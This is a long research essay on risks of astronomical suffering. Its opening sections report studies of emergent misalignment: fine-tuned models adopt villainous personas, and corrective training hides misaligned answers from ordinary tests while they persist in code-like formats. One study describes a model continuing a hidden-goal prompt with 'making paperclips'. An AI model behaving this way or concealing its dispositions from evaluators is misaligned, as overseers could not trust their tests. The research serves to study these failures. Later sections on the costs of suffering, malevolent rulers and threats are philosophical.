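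Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, a model's answers tended to be worse when the question was closer to the training examples in the original model's internal representation (the average correlation between distance and badness was −0.73). Models told to play an evil character showed no such pattern. Changing the format of the training examples, such as by rewriting medical advice as code, roughly halved the misalignment even though the content stayed the same.

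This is strong evidence against a complete change of character, but a weaker version of the explanation is still possible. A model might learn to play the villain in situations that resemble its training and the helpful assistant in others. Dubiński and colleagues found models that behave this way.

### Restored answers and restored motives

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they asked for the answers in a format that resembled code, the rate was about ten times as high, though only 0.41%. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in that format.

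Mixing good and bad examples hid much more of the misalignment from tests that used only ordinary questions. A model trained on 90% insecure code and 10% good conversation gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions but to 25% of those in the code-like format.

Wang and colleagues found that the copy of GPT-4o they restored with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the copy they restored with secure code. They suggest that good examples from another field mainly suppress the spread of bad behaviour without undoing what the model originally learned.

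A low rate of bad answers can therefore mean that the training removed a bad disposition or taught the model when not to show it. Removing the disposition could take far more than 120 examples, and nobody has a reliable way to tell when it is gone. The same doubt applies to harmful training, since a model that gives villainous answers to 20% of questions may have kept most of its good dispositions.

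### How this differs from a sign error

Emergent misalignment can happen even when training works correctly, unlike the GPT-2 incident, which was caused by a sign error. Training makes the bad examples more likely, and the model's existing associations spread the effect to other subjects.

Reversing an objective also pushes a model towards the lowest score on a particular scale, whereas selecting a character makes it act like someone in its training data, who may be nasty without being the worst possible on any scale. For example, a villain in a novel usually wants money or power and has little interest in maximising suffering.

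But an error in training on one narrow task can cause bad behaviour on others. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded *inaccurate* answers in one field, in effect a deliberate sign error. The models behaved badly well beyond that field, and some referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. An accidental sign error in the reward for one minor task might have the same effect.

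### Villains and active disvalue

Much of what these models write reads like imitation. Wang and colleagues say the toxic persona writes like a comically evil character, and several other features that control misalignment relate to sarcasm. When Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning for it, using a phrase about hiding a secret goal, it continued with "making paperclips", the standard goal of dangerous AIs in thought experiments. They think it very unlikely that training had given Claude any such goal.

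A model that is only imitating a thief can still empty a bank account it has access to. Whether it is imitating or pursuing a goal matters more for harms that take a long time, because a system with a goal will try another way when its first plan fails, while an imitator may switch to a different role. Marks and colleagues leave open whether a model has any goals of its own apart from those of the character it is playing.

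Suppose a model acts maliciously in 20% of its decisions, each independent of the others. If one malicious decision out of ten is enough to destroy something valuable, the chance of destruction is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If a project to cause lasting suffering needs ten malicious decisions in a row, the chance is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Real decisions aren't independent, and a model that has started playing a villain may well continue, which would make the second figure much too low. Still, a model that is only sometimes malicious is more likely to destroy something valuable than to cause lasting suffering.

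Emergent misalignment weakens the reassuring argument that a random process is unlikely to produce a goal as specific as causing suffering. Pre-training already teaches language models in detail about suffering and about people who enjoy inflicting it, so fine-tuning on a few thousand examples that never mention suffering might be enough to bring out a cruel character. Pre-training also teaches them about kindness in equal detail, and a few hundred examples can bring it out.

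Nobody has shown that these models would choose to create suffering if they could. Domingues and colleagues measure eight behaviours, including deception, dangerous advice and hostility to humans, but a model could score badly on all eight and still choose an empty world over one full of suffering.

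## What suffering and happiness cost to produce

Suppose one AI system were built to fill the universe with suffering and another to fill it with happiness, each with the same limited supply of energy and computing hardware. If a given amount of suffering took a tenth of the energy that an equal amount of happiness did, the first system could make the universe ten times as bad as the second could make it good. The energy needed to produce suffering therefore affects how bad the worst futures could be, even if nobody is likely to aim for them.

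### Hedonium and dolorium

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about AI and the long-term future, raised this question in a 2012 blog post, "Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?" According to *Hedonium*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, the post introduced the terms "hedonium" and "dolorium", which others have since adopted. Hedonium is hypothetical computing matter arranged to yield the most pleasure per unit of energy, and dolorium is its equivalent for pain.

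Shulman lets H stand for the units of pleasure (hedons) that hedonium produces per joule, and D for the units of pain (dolors) that dolorium produces per joule. By default, he expects that H = D "by symmetry". If he is right, and a universe of hedonium is worth +100, then a universe of dolorium is worth −100 and a universe split equally between them is worth 0.

Everyday experience seems to contradict this, since few people can think of any pleasure for which they would accept an equally long period of torture. Shulman replies that the experience of animals, including humans, is a poor guide to what is possible, because natural selection favored pains stronger than pleasures.

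### Why animals may feel pain more strongly

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, explain the evolutionary argument in more detail. If stronger feelings produce more effort, natural selection should match the strength of a feeling to how much is at stake for reproduction. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments may lose all its remaining chances to reproduce. Each second of eating or mating affects reproduction far less, because starving takes weeks and a minute of mating produces few offspring on average.

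For example, an animal might go on to have four more surviving offspring on average. Ten seconds in a fire could reduce that number to zero, while ten seconds of mating might raise it by a hundredth. The stakes are then 400 times as high in the fire. The feelings needn't differ in intensity by the same factor, but we would expect the pain of the burn to be stronger than the pleasure of mating.

Natural selection has also limited pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom note that the enjoyment of food depends on hunger, and that boredom and tolerance weaken repeated pleasures. An animal that could feel endless pleasure without effort would stop looking for food and mates. Pain needs fewer such limits because animals don't look for easy ways to feel more of it.

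Engineers designing a digital mind could leave these limits out. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that designers could make its pleasures as rewarding as the worst torments are punishing, and perhaps create bliss or misery beyond anything humans can feel. The evolutionary argument therefore supports equal efficiency only indirectly, by explaining why animals would feel pain more strongly even if H = D.

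Magnus Vinding doubts that designed minds would be free of the imbalance. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* (2022), he argues that if very intense suffering helped animals compete, it might also help digital minds compete.

Competition would favor strong motivation, but pleasure might supply it as well as pain. A worker that feels +10 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails has as much to gain from success as one that feels 0 when it succeeds and −10 when it fails. A mind with a recent backup would also lose little in a fatal accident, so it would have less need for the overwhelming alarm an animal feels in a fire. Still, Vinding's argument is a good reason not to assume that advanced technology will automatically remove the imbalance.

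### What counts as a unit

In his reply to Shulman, the philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) thinks it is too early to say whether H equals D, because nobody has explained what the units are. He gives the example of comparing fear with pride. If fear is measured in "fearons" and pride in "pridons", it makes no sense to ask which unit takes more energy to produce until someone says how much fear or pride each one contains.

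A common proposal is to define a unit of pleasure or pain as a just noticeable difference, the smallest change someone can detect. This might work for mild human feelings, but hardware designed to produce as many of these units as possible might not feel anything very intense. Knutsson writes that some people would consider this cheating.

Shulman also suggests using the choices that people and animals make, and the number of neurons involved, as evidence. Counting neurons doesn't solve the problem, because we would have to know that a pleasure and a pain were the same size before comparing the neurons needed for each.

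Choices are a more promising way to compare pleasure with pain. The philosopher Shriver points out in *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare* that people often decide an evening's fun is worth the next day's hangover. We could call a pleasure and a pain equal in size if someone is only just willing to accept the pain for the sake of the pleasure.

This method fails for extreme feelings, which matter most for hedonium and dolorium. In *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* (2015), Tomasik writes that a person under torture may be willing to give up all future pleasure to make it stop, though the same person might have agreed beforehand to endure the torture for that pleasure. Likewise, someone at the height of pleasure might accept any amount of later suffering to prolong it. The exchange rate depends on when people are asked, and Tomasik thinks no moment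 gives an impartial answer.

Choices also don't show where the neutral point between pleasure and pain is. Tomasik describes a simple learning program that receives rewards between 0 and 1. If 0.5 is neutral, a reward of 0.7 is a pleasure of 0.2 and a reward of 0.3 is a pain of 0.2, so they cancel. If 1 is neutral, both rewards are painful, but the program may behave exactly the same way.

Knutsson's objection is a strong one against any precise claim that H = D, but it applies equally to the claim that pain takes fewer resources to produce than pleasure. Some comparisons are still meaningful. Most people would agree that a second of agony contains more pain than a second of mild warmth contains pleasure, even without a unit for either.

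### Totals, peaks and the cost of design

Even with agreed units, equal efficiency would leave two other questions open. The first is how intense the feelings would be. H and D measure the total amount of feeling that a joule can produce, and a thousand dolors could be one mind in agony or a thousand minds with a slight itch. Knutsson points out that pain could peak at a much higher intensity than pleasure even if H = D.

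Energy efficiency doesn't measure how intense pleasure or pain is at its peak. That doesn't matter to someone who simply adds up pleasure and pain, since they care only about the total, but the peak matters more to someone who thinks that no number of itches could be as bad as one case of torture.

Knutsson also asks what it costs to design the hardware and its software, which H and D leave out. Dolorium could be easier to invent than hedonium but cost the same to run. For example, designing pain-producing hardware could cost $1 million and designing pleasure-producing hardware $1 billion, even if a dollar spent afterwards would buy the same amount of pain or pleasure.

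| Total budget | Left to spend on pain | Left to spend on pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $1.999 billion | $1 billion |
| $1 trillion | $999.999 billion | $999 billion |

With the smaller budget, the resources needed for design mean that pain takes half as much to produce overall as happiness. With the larger one, the difference is about 0.1%, which would be negligible for a project that used the resources of a galaxy. Design requirements could still determine what a small group can produce, or which kind of hardware people learn to build first.

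### Whether pleasure has an opposite number to agony

Vinding questions the symmetry because, like Knutsson, he doubts that positive value exists. He argues that happy states such as gratitude and amusement are not the positive counterpart of suffering, and that a completely undisturbed state of mind may be as good as any state can be. The ancient Epicureans similarly held that pleasure reaches its limit when all pain is gone. If this is right, hedonium would have no positive value, however much energy it used.

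Vinding's evidence is partly introspective. He cites Roger Thisdell, a meditator who reports many kinds of unusually intense bliss but still denies that pleasure is a positive good. Other people who have felt great joy would disagree, and there is no obvious way to check who has described the experience correctly. Vinding's stronger objection is that Shulman's post offers little defence of the words "by symmetry".

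Tomasik gives suffering much more moral priority than happiness, but he finds the two roughly symmetric as processes. In both, the brain detects something, judges it good or bad, learns from it and plans what to do next. Most of these steps look like mirror images, since suffering makes an animal try to stop what is happening and happiness makes it try to continue. A few, such as the hormones the body releases, differ in kind.

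Shriver argues from neuroscience that pain and pleasure are separate systems. Some patients with damage to parts of the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, still feel pain but say it no longer bothers them. Damage to the insula can have a similar effect. Pleasure depends on different areas. Damage to the ventral pallidum, a small structure deep in the brain, can leave a person unable to feel pleasure.

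The pleasure system may also be more delicate. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, a 2018 review, a small, fragile brain circuit generates the enjoyment of a reward, while a larger, more robust one generates the desire for it. The review suggests this may be one reason people have intense desires more often than intense pleasures.

Brain scans give some support to the opposite view. In *Brain representations of affective valence and intensity in sustained pleasure and pain* (2024), Lee, Lee and colleagues scanned 58 people during long-lasting pleasure and pain to look for activity common to both. Soo Ahn Lee, the first author, told Medical Xpress (2024) that pain and pleasure "share the same underlying emotional information on pleasantness and unpleasantness".

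The two findings can both be true. Shriver notes that damage to a brain area can show that a feeling depends on it, whereas scans show only which areas are active. Separate circuits might produce pain and pleasure, and other areas might then register both on a common scale. The philosopher Ole Martin Moen defends a similar idea in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, which argues that pleasures and pains are opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary.

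A heater and an air conditioner are different machines, though a thermometer can measure the effect of both, and warming a room by one degree may not take the same energy as cooling it by one degree. If pain and pleasure also depend on different mechanisms, we have less reason to expect that producing them would take equal resources, but we don't know which would take less. We can't reliably infer the answer from the fragility of the brain's pleasure circuit, because hedonium wouldn't need to copy that circuit.

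### Good and bad states in language models

Researchers have begun to look for something like pleasure and pain in language models, where they can measure and change the internal activity directly. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Han and colleagues trained a small model to find its way through a maze described in text, rewarding it for reaching one kind of tile and penalizing it for reaching another. The patterns of activity for good and bad results were nearly exact opposites, as one would expect if a single scale ran from bad to good.

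Other results suggest that models handle negative and positive material through two separate processes. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) found that models process negative material in their early layers, the first stages of computation, and positive material later, and concluded that the two are not ends of one scale. But *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) used another method and found that positive emotion words had the advantage in the early layers and negative ones in the late layers. Because the order reversed when the method changed, neither result is a good basis for saying which kind of state takes less computation.

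*AI Wellbeing* (2026) describes how a team at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, changed these states deliberately by searching for text and images that a model would prefer to almost anything else. One successful text described warm sunlight, fresh bread and the company of friends. As with the drug search, reversing the method also found the opposite extreme, inputs that the models strongly dispreferred.

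This is evidence about how much effort the search takes, and perhaps not about feelings. Williams argues that experiments of this kind don't distinguish pleasure and pain from preferences, value judgements, or role-playing. The Center for AI Safety also says that today's systems are not necessarily conscious.

### Complex goods and simple pain

Shulman's default concerns pleasure, but many people think a good future needs more than that. Chi (2024), in *Complexity of value but not disvalue implies more focus on s-risk*, argues that these people should expect the best things to take more resources to produce than the worst. They tend to think that the best lives combine friendship, love, meaning and beauty, but that extreme pain is terrible even though it is simple. If complex things take more computation, pain will produce more disvalue per joule than a good life will produce value.

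The argument depends on what "complex" means. On LessWrong, the claim that human values are complex means that they take a long description to specify, whereas Chi means that good things take a lot of computation to run. Something can be complex in one sense but not the other. A few lines of code can have a computer calculating digits of pi for a thousand years, while a film takes up a large file but plays easily on a phone. The fragility of value may therefore make a good future hard to specify without making it take a lot of computation to run.

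In a comment on the post, Lukas Gloor, who also works on s-risks, gives a better reason to expect happiness to take more resources to sustain than suffering. Many people want real relationships with others who have their own memories and make their own choices. They would be disappointed by a utopia in which everyone lived alone in a simulation with characters who existed only to please them. A dystopia can be repetitive and solitary and still be just as horrible, and those features might make it worse. Gloor concludes that suffering minds could be packed together more tightly than happy ones.

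Another commenter, calebp, objects that bad things can be just as complex as good ones, since friendship and love have opposites in hostility and hate. A program that made two robots behave like enemies would probably be about as long as one that made them behave like friends. MichaelStJules agrees but replies that something can be very bad without being complex. Almost everyone considers extreme pain very bad on its own, and there is no equally simple good that almost everyone considers equally great. Many people would discount the joy of someone whose loving partner was secretly pretending, but few would discount agony because it rested on a false belief.

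The reply succeeds against calebp, but the extra computation needed for real company could be small. In a shared world, each friend also has a good life, so simulating them produces happiness too, whereas a solitary simulation has to use computation on characters who enjoy nothing. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that engineers might reduce friendship to its essential parts, such as loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history, and provide these more efficiently than human life does.

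A varied life may be harder to produce with few resources than a single intense pleasure. *Questions about and Objections to* "Sharing the World with Digital Minds", a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a mind that never tired of one intense pleasure would do well if only pleasure mattered. But if the best lives need a balance of different goods, never getting bored might be a disadvantage, because the mind would have no reason to move on to anything else.

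| What makes a life good | Cheapest way to produce a lot of good | Cost compared with equally great suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure alone | One intense pleasure, repeated | Perhaps the same |
| A balance of real goods | Varied lives in a shared world | Probably higher, by an unknown factor |
| Only the absence of suffering | None, since nothing is better than zero | No amount of good could make up for it |

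### How much suffering would cancel the rest

The effect of a difference in cost is easy to calculate. Suppose a unit of good takes ten times as much computation as an equal unit of bad. Let *x* be the share of all resources that goes to producing the bad, with the rest going to the good. They cancel when

*x* = (1 − *x*)/10

Multiplying by 10 gives 10*x* = 1 − *x*, so *x* = 1/11, or about 9%. If a civilisation had 11 computers, one producing suffering would cancel out the happiness produced by the other ten. More generally, if happiness takes *k* times as many resources to produce as an equal amount of suffering, using 1/(*k* + 1) of all resources to produce suffering would cancel out the happiness produced by the rest.

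| Cost of a unit of good, relative to a unit of bad | Share spent on the bad that cancels the rest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |

The table shows why the resources needed to produce good and bad matter, but also that a large difference between them need not make the future bad. If producing good takes ten times as many resources as producing an equal amount of bad, and 1% of resources go to suffering, the future still achieves about 89% of the value it would have with no suffering. The millionth of resources in the earlier example of painful by-products would cancel everything else only if good took about a million times as many resources to produce as bad.

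A commenter called River argues that we should compare the happiness and suffering we expect, rather than the best and worst possible. Chi agrees, and presents the argument about extremes only as a reply to people who ignore s-risks because they assume the extremes are equal. How much suffering we should expect depends mainly on who would devote resources to causing it.

### Cost and moral weight

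People often say that suffering is worse than happiness is good. They could mean that the two differ in how much energy it takes to produce a feeling of a given size, or in how much that feeling counts morally. Tomasik thinks a mind could probably feel pleasure as intense as the worst pain, but he would still refuse, on moral grounds, to press a button that created one tortured person and two blissful ones.

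Shulman proposed distinguishing ordinary utilitarians from those who give more weight to suffering by asking how much hedonium they would want in exchange for some dolorium. Knutsson objects that two people who give different answers might disagree about ethics, or only about how much happiness and suffering the hardware could produce.

Mixing them up can also lead someone to count the same asymmetry twice. Suppose a joule can produce either a minute of agony or a minute of equally intense bliss, and Anna thinks the agony counts ten times as much. If *w* is the moral weight of the bad relative to the good, the share of resources that must go to producing suffering to cancel the happiness produced by the rest is 1/(1 + *k* × *w*).

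| How Anna measures a unit | Cost of good, *k* | Weight of bad, *w* | Share that cancels the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| By intensity | 1 | 10 | 1/11 |
| By moral value | 10 | 1 | 1/11 |
| By moral value, then weighted again | 10 | 10 | 1/101 |

The first two rows describe the same opinion in different units. Measured by moral value, good takes ten times as much to produce as bad, because it takes ten minutes of bliss to make up for one minute of agony. The last row is a mistake because it counts Anna's opinion twice, first in calculating how much it takes to produce good and then as a weight.

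Part of the argument about complex goods may rest on a moral judgement. A solitary simulation of bliss may use no more energy than a solitary simulation of torture. Only someone who thinks solitary bliss is worth little would call the bliss simulation an inefficient way to produce value.

Chi's post also includes an argument from moral uncertainty. Many people think it most likely that the best happiness and the worst suffering matter equally, but they give some credence to suffering mattering more and hardly any to happiness mattering more. Someone who thought suffering was equally likely to matter 1 or 10 times as much as happiness would give it an average weight of 5.5. This average is reasonable if the weight of 10 reflects a belief about the urgency of relieving pain. If it reflects a belief that simple pleasures are worth little, it should not be combined with an estimate of the resources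 needed to produce happiness if that estimate already discounts those pleasures.

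## Who aims at good and who aims at harm

Arguments about how hard good and bad outcomes are to reach don't establish how many people will try to reach them. Even if producing agony took a tenth of the energy needed for equally intense bliss, the future would contain little agony unless somebody spent that energy. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks that people's intentions favour good outcomes strongly enough to give some grounds for optimism. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he argues that people sometimes produce good things because those things are good, but "rarely produce bad things just because they are bad".

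MacAskill thinks even the worst atrocities have typically been side effects of other actions or means to some other end. A tyrant, for example, may torture people partly to hold on to power or show off status. MacAskill concludes that the best possible future is much more likely than the worst one. Persson and Savulescu accept his point about motives but think he infers too much from it, because people can do enormous harm without wanting it for its own sake.

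### A small target that people aim at

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought compare a near-best future to powered flight, a small target that people hit because they aimed at it. Very few genomes produce working wings, but flight evolved more than once in animals because it helped them survive and reproduce. The share of possible arrangements that would succeed can therefore be a poor guide to how often success happens.

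Aircraft designers know when they have failed, because a badly designed aircraft crashes or never leaves the ground. People trying to build a good future may lack such clear feedback. A civilisation that wrongly believed its digital workers felt nothing might never find out, and Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people could design such workers never to complain. Chickens can't protest or go on strike, which is how victims of discrimination have often won better treatment.

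A torture chamber is also unlikely to arise by chance, but people have built many of them. Deliberate effort makes an outcome more likely whether it is good or bad, so the flight example is encouraging only if much more effort goes towards good outcomes than bad ones.

MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He now puts it at 5–10%, partly because of arguments like this one. The estimate is an average over possible futures, so it would fit either a 7% chance of the best future and a 93% chance of a worthless one, or the certainty of a decent future worth 7% of the best. He reached the figure by considered judgement rather than calculation.

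### Whether people will aim at what is best

The estimate is still low because Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people will aim at what is best. Someone who simply wants to fight poverty or support a friend may carry on even after learning that something else would do more good, while someone who wants to do whatever is best would change course. Moorhouse and MacAskill think few people today want to do whatever is best, or would want to follow the conclusions they might reach after a million years of reflection.

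They also think present agreement about morality is weak evidence that people will agree later. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after 10 metres, but far apart after 100 miles. Similarly, people with superintelligent advisers could reflect on morality for much longer than people do now, and their views could end up far apart because they start from different intuitions and trust different arguments.

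Figures from Forethought suggest that greater wealth does not make people more generous, even though they might run out of things to buy for themselves. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Some selfish desires also have no natural limit, such as wanting to own more galaxies than a rival.

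Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant life close to home, while a small minority wants to fill distant galaxies with happy beings. The majority could keep the Milky Way and let the minority have the other galaxies, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. A minority that cared about digital minds could also pay others to treat them well. But trade helps much less if several groups want the same galaxies for incompatible purposes.

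Self-interest could also lead people to benefit others. Most people who made the world richer were trying to make themselves richer, and Adam Smith observed that we owe our dinner to the baker's self-interest. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that self-interest would be enough to reach a near-best future. A selfish person has no reason to create happy people who will never do anything in return, and might have a reason to create miserable servants.

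Apart from the point about servants, these are mostly reasons to expect a future that is less good than it could be. A civilisation that wanted only comfort and entertainment could still be much better than a lifeless world.

### One person in a million

The intention argument is about what people usually want, but a few unusual people may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a million people have the means to cause one, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of using them in any given year. The chance that nobody does is 0.999999 to the millionth power, or about 37%, so the chance of a catastrophe is about 63% a year.

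| People with the means | Yearly chance that someone uses it | The same chance if each person is half as likely to |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1 million | 63% | 39% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 99.3% |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

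Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Each person could destroy only about one city, but he expects that hundreds of people would do so, out of hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity. The world avoided this because the material for a bomb turned out to be very hard to make, which nobody could have known before doing the physics.

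Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world is governed very differently. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. At present, governments can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law or be reliably stopped from harming one another. A few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would also destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

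A technology can be a black ball without being very easy to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a disease that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. He names Aum Shinrikyo as a group that would probably have used such a weapon.

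The same arithmetic can also favour benefit. If each of a million researchers has a one-in-a-million chance of discovering a cure this year, there is a 63% chance that somebody will, and everyone can then use it. But one cure doesn't make up for a catastrophe that kills everyone.

### When ordinary motives are enough

Bostrom also describes black balls that would be dangerous even if nobody wanted to destroy anything. During the Cold War, each superpower could hide enough nuclear weapons in submarines to strike back after an attack. If submarines had been easy to find, whichever side struck first might have survived almost unharmed. The two governments could then have gone to war out of fear of each other, even if both preferred peace.

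In another case, many people each do a little damage for a small gain, as in a much worse version of global warming. Suppose civilisation collapses if half the world's people take an action that saves each of them a share of their income. Bostrom suspects that a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt them. Suppose the saving needed was 1%, and people became so much more altruistic that it rose to 2%. This would prevent the collapse only if the action saved them between 1% and 2%.

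Civilisation might also end by accident, after careful people judge an experiment worth the risk. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to release the energy of 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it released 15 million because they had overlooked a reaction. Before the first atomic bomb test, other scientists had calculated that it wouldn't set fire to the atmosphere, and fortunately they were right.

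### Remedies that create other dangers

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world, including restricting technological development and changing people's motives. Stopping all research would have huge drawbacks and probably be impossible, though people could slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Changing people's motives would help if only a few governments or laboratories had access to the technology. It would help much less if everyone did, since nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation.

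For example, suppose the number of attackers needed to cause devastation could be anything from 1 to 100,000, and is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, and so on. If 10,000 people are willing to attack, the chance of devastation is 80%. Persuading half of them not to attack reduces it only to about 74%. Bostrom similarly guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut this kind of risk by 5% or 10%.

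That leaves much more effective policing and much stronger global governance. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, while AI monitors the feeds for signs of an attack. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. He also argues that governments might have to build it before they knew of any black ball, because a dangerous discovery could spread online within days.

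Bostrom doesn't say whether this would be worth doing overall, and he lists several objections. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or help an intolerant majority suppress everyone else. If a world government adopted a harmful ideology, people might never get to try an alternative. Mass surveillance might also turn some otherwise harmless people against society.

The economist Robin Hanson has a different objection. In his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, poisons, germs or hacking. He also worries that people make bad policy when they focus on extreme and very unlikely cases. The lack of an observed trend is somewhat reassuring about familiar weapons, but less so about a sudden discovery like the easy nuclear bomb, which wouldn't have appeared in any data until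 somebody had used it.

Constant surveillance, one of Bostrom's remedies, might prevent a stranger from destroying everything of value, but it would also give whoever controlled it the power to keep people in misery with no hope of escape. Whether it would be worth that risk depends on who is likely to end up in control.

### Malevolent rulers

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, worry that the people who gain the most power may be unusually cruel. They call people "malevolent" if they score very high on at least some of four traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They cite Albert Speer, a minister in Hitler's government, who said that Hitler repeatedly watched a film of his would-be assassins being hanged. Rewatching the hangings would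 not have helped Hitler stay in power, as the hangings themselves may have. If Speer was right, Hitler enjoyed his victims' suffering for its own sake, which people seldom do.

Malevolent people often crave power and may be better at getting it, so they may be more common among rulers than in the general population. If 1% of people were malevolent and they were ten times as likely as anyone else to become rulers, about 9% of rulers would be malevolent.

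Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that a link between cruel leaders and atrocities doesn't prove the cruelty caused them. Political instability and extreme ideologies may matter more. Historians may also look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and overlook it in those who did good. But Althaus and Baumann point out that some people who rose to power in autocratic systems, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, used it fairly well, which suggests a ruler's character makes a difference. They still consider the evidence fairly weak that malevolent leaders increase long-term risks such as war and totalitarianism.

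It would also be hard to keep malevolent people out of office. Psychologists mostly measure malevolent traits with interviews and questionnaires, and a clever person can lie in both. Much of the research on psychopaths uses prisoners, who may differ from the patient and charming people who never get caught. Althaus and Baumann therefore want researchers to develop tests that people can't cheat.

So far, any ruler who wanted to keep large numbers of people suffering has needed many others to build and guard the prisons. Some of them might refuse, and the ruler would eventually die. Althaus and Baumann fear that advanced AI and the ability to copy minds into computers could remove both limits, by replacing the human helpers with obedient machines and making a dictator immortal.

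Sharing power makes it more likely that someone malevolent holds some of it, but less likely that they hold all of it. Using the figures above, a single ruler of the world would have a 9% chance of being malevolent. If 20 independently chosen rulers shared control equally, there would be an 85% chance that at least one was malevolent, but almost no chance that all of them were. On average, 9% of power would be in malevolent hands either way. Sharing power is better if the other rulers can restrain a malevolent one, but worse if he can threaten them.

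### People who think others deserve to suffer

The intention argument also has a gap, because people can aim at suffering that they consider good. Someone who believes that evil people deserve eternal torment may want to create it and feel no guilt.

*Convergence and Compromise* gives little attention to this possibility, but *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay cross-posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a survey of 1,084 people about it. Respondents said whether humanity should create hell to punish evil people forever if it didn't already exist, how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and how many people deserve it. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% wanted to create hell, chose "forever", and thought at least 1% of humanity deserved this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19–25% gave all three answers.

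The survey had about a thousand respondents across at least six countries, so the figures for each country are imprecise. Agreeing with a survey question also has no consequences, and many of these people might be horrified if they saw the punishment carried out. Even so, the answers make it hard to maintain that almost nobody would want extreme suffering to exist.

The essay describes fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win. It attributes about 174 million deaths, or 69% of deaths from mass violence since 1800, to fanatical actors. These classifications involve a lot of judgement. The count also leaves out factory farming and accidental famines, so it can't show that people cause more harm on purpose than as a by-product.

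Deaths are a poor measure of active disvalue too. The essay gives the example of North Korea, whose government has caused perhaps a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades but keeps most of the country's 26 million people poor, frightened and unable to leave.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* also argues that intentions will matter more as technology improves. Famine and infectious disease kill a much smaller share of people than they did in 1800, because people have learned to prevent them. A civilisation with great control over its surroundings might suffer mainly from what powerful people choose to do. Better technology would then help people achieve more of what they intend, whether good or cruel.

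### Threats

Someone who doesn't care about suffering could still have a reason to threaten it. Forethought gives the example of Alice, who is indifferent to animals, and Bob, who cares about them a great deal. Alice could threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he refuses, she might carry out the threat so that people believe her next time, even though she gains nothing from the animals' pain itself.

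Both sides of an ordinary trade are glad they met, but Bob would be better off if Alice had never existed. Even if he gives in to her threat, he loses resources he could have used for something good. The threat also depends on good intentions, because Alice would have no reason to threaten the animals if nobody cared about them.

Nobody knows how often threats would be carried out in a future with advanced AI. Carrying out a threat uses resources, and a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out, so well-informed parties would have good reasons to avoid that outcome. But people misjudge each other, and some may be too proud or hateful to back down. Althaus and Baumann cite studies linking malevolent traits to threats of punishment at work, though a workplace is very different from a negotiation between civilisations.

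Moorhouse and MacAskill write that there is little public research on threats, partly because spreading it might encourage people to make them. They haven't studied the subject in depth, but they think even a small share of resources spent carrying out threats could cancel much of a good future, depending on how value adds up.

On some moral views, value is bounded, so there is a limit to how good a future can be, however many happy lives it contains. It also matters whether good and bad are added together before the limit applies or each has its own limit, for example when a future contains a million units of good and threats that are carried out create a thousand units of bad.

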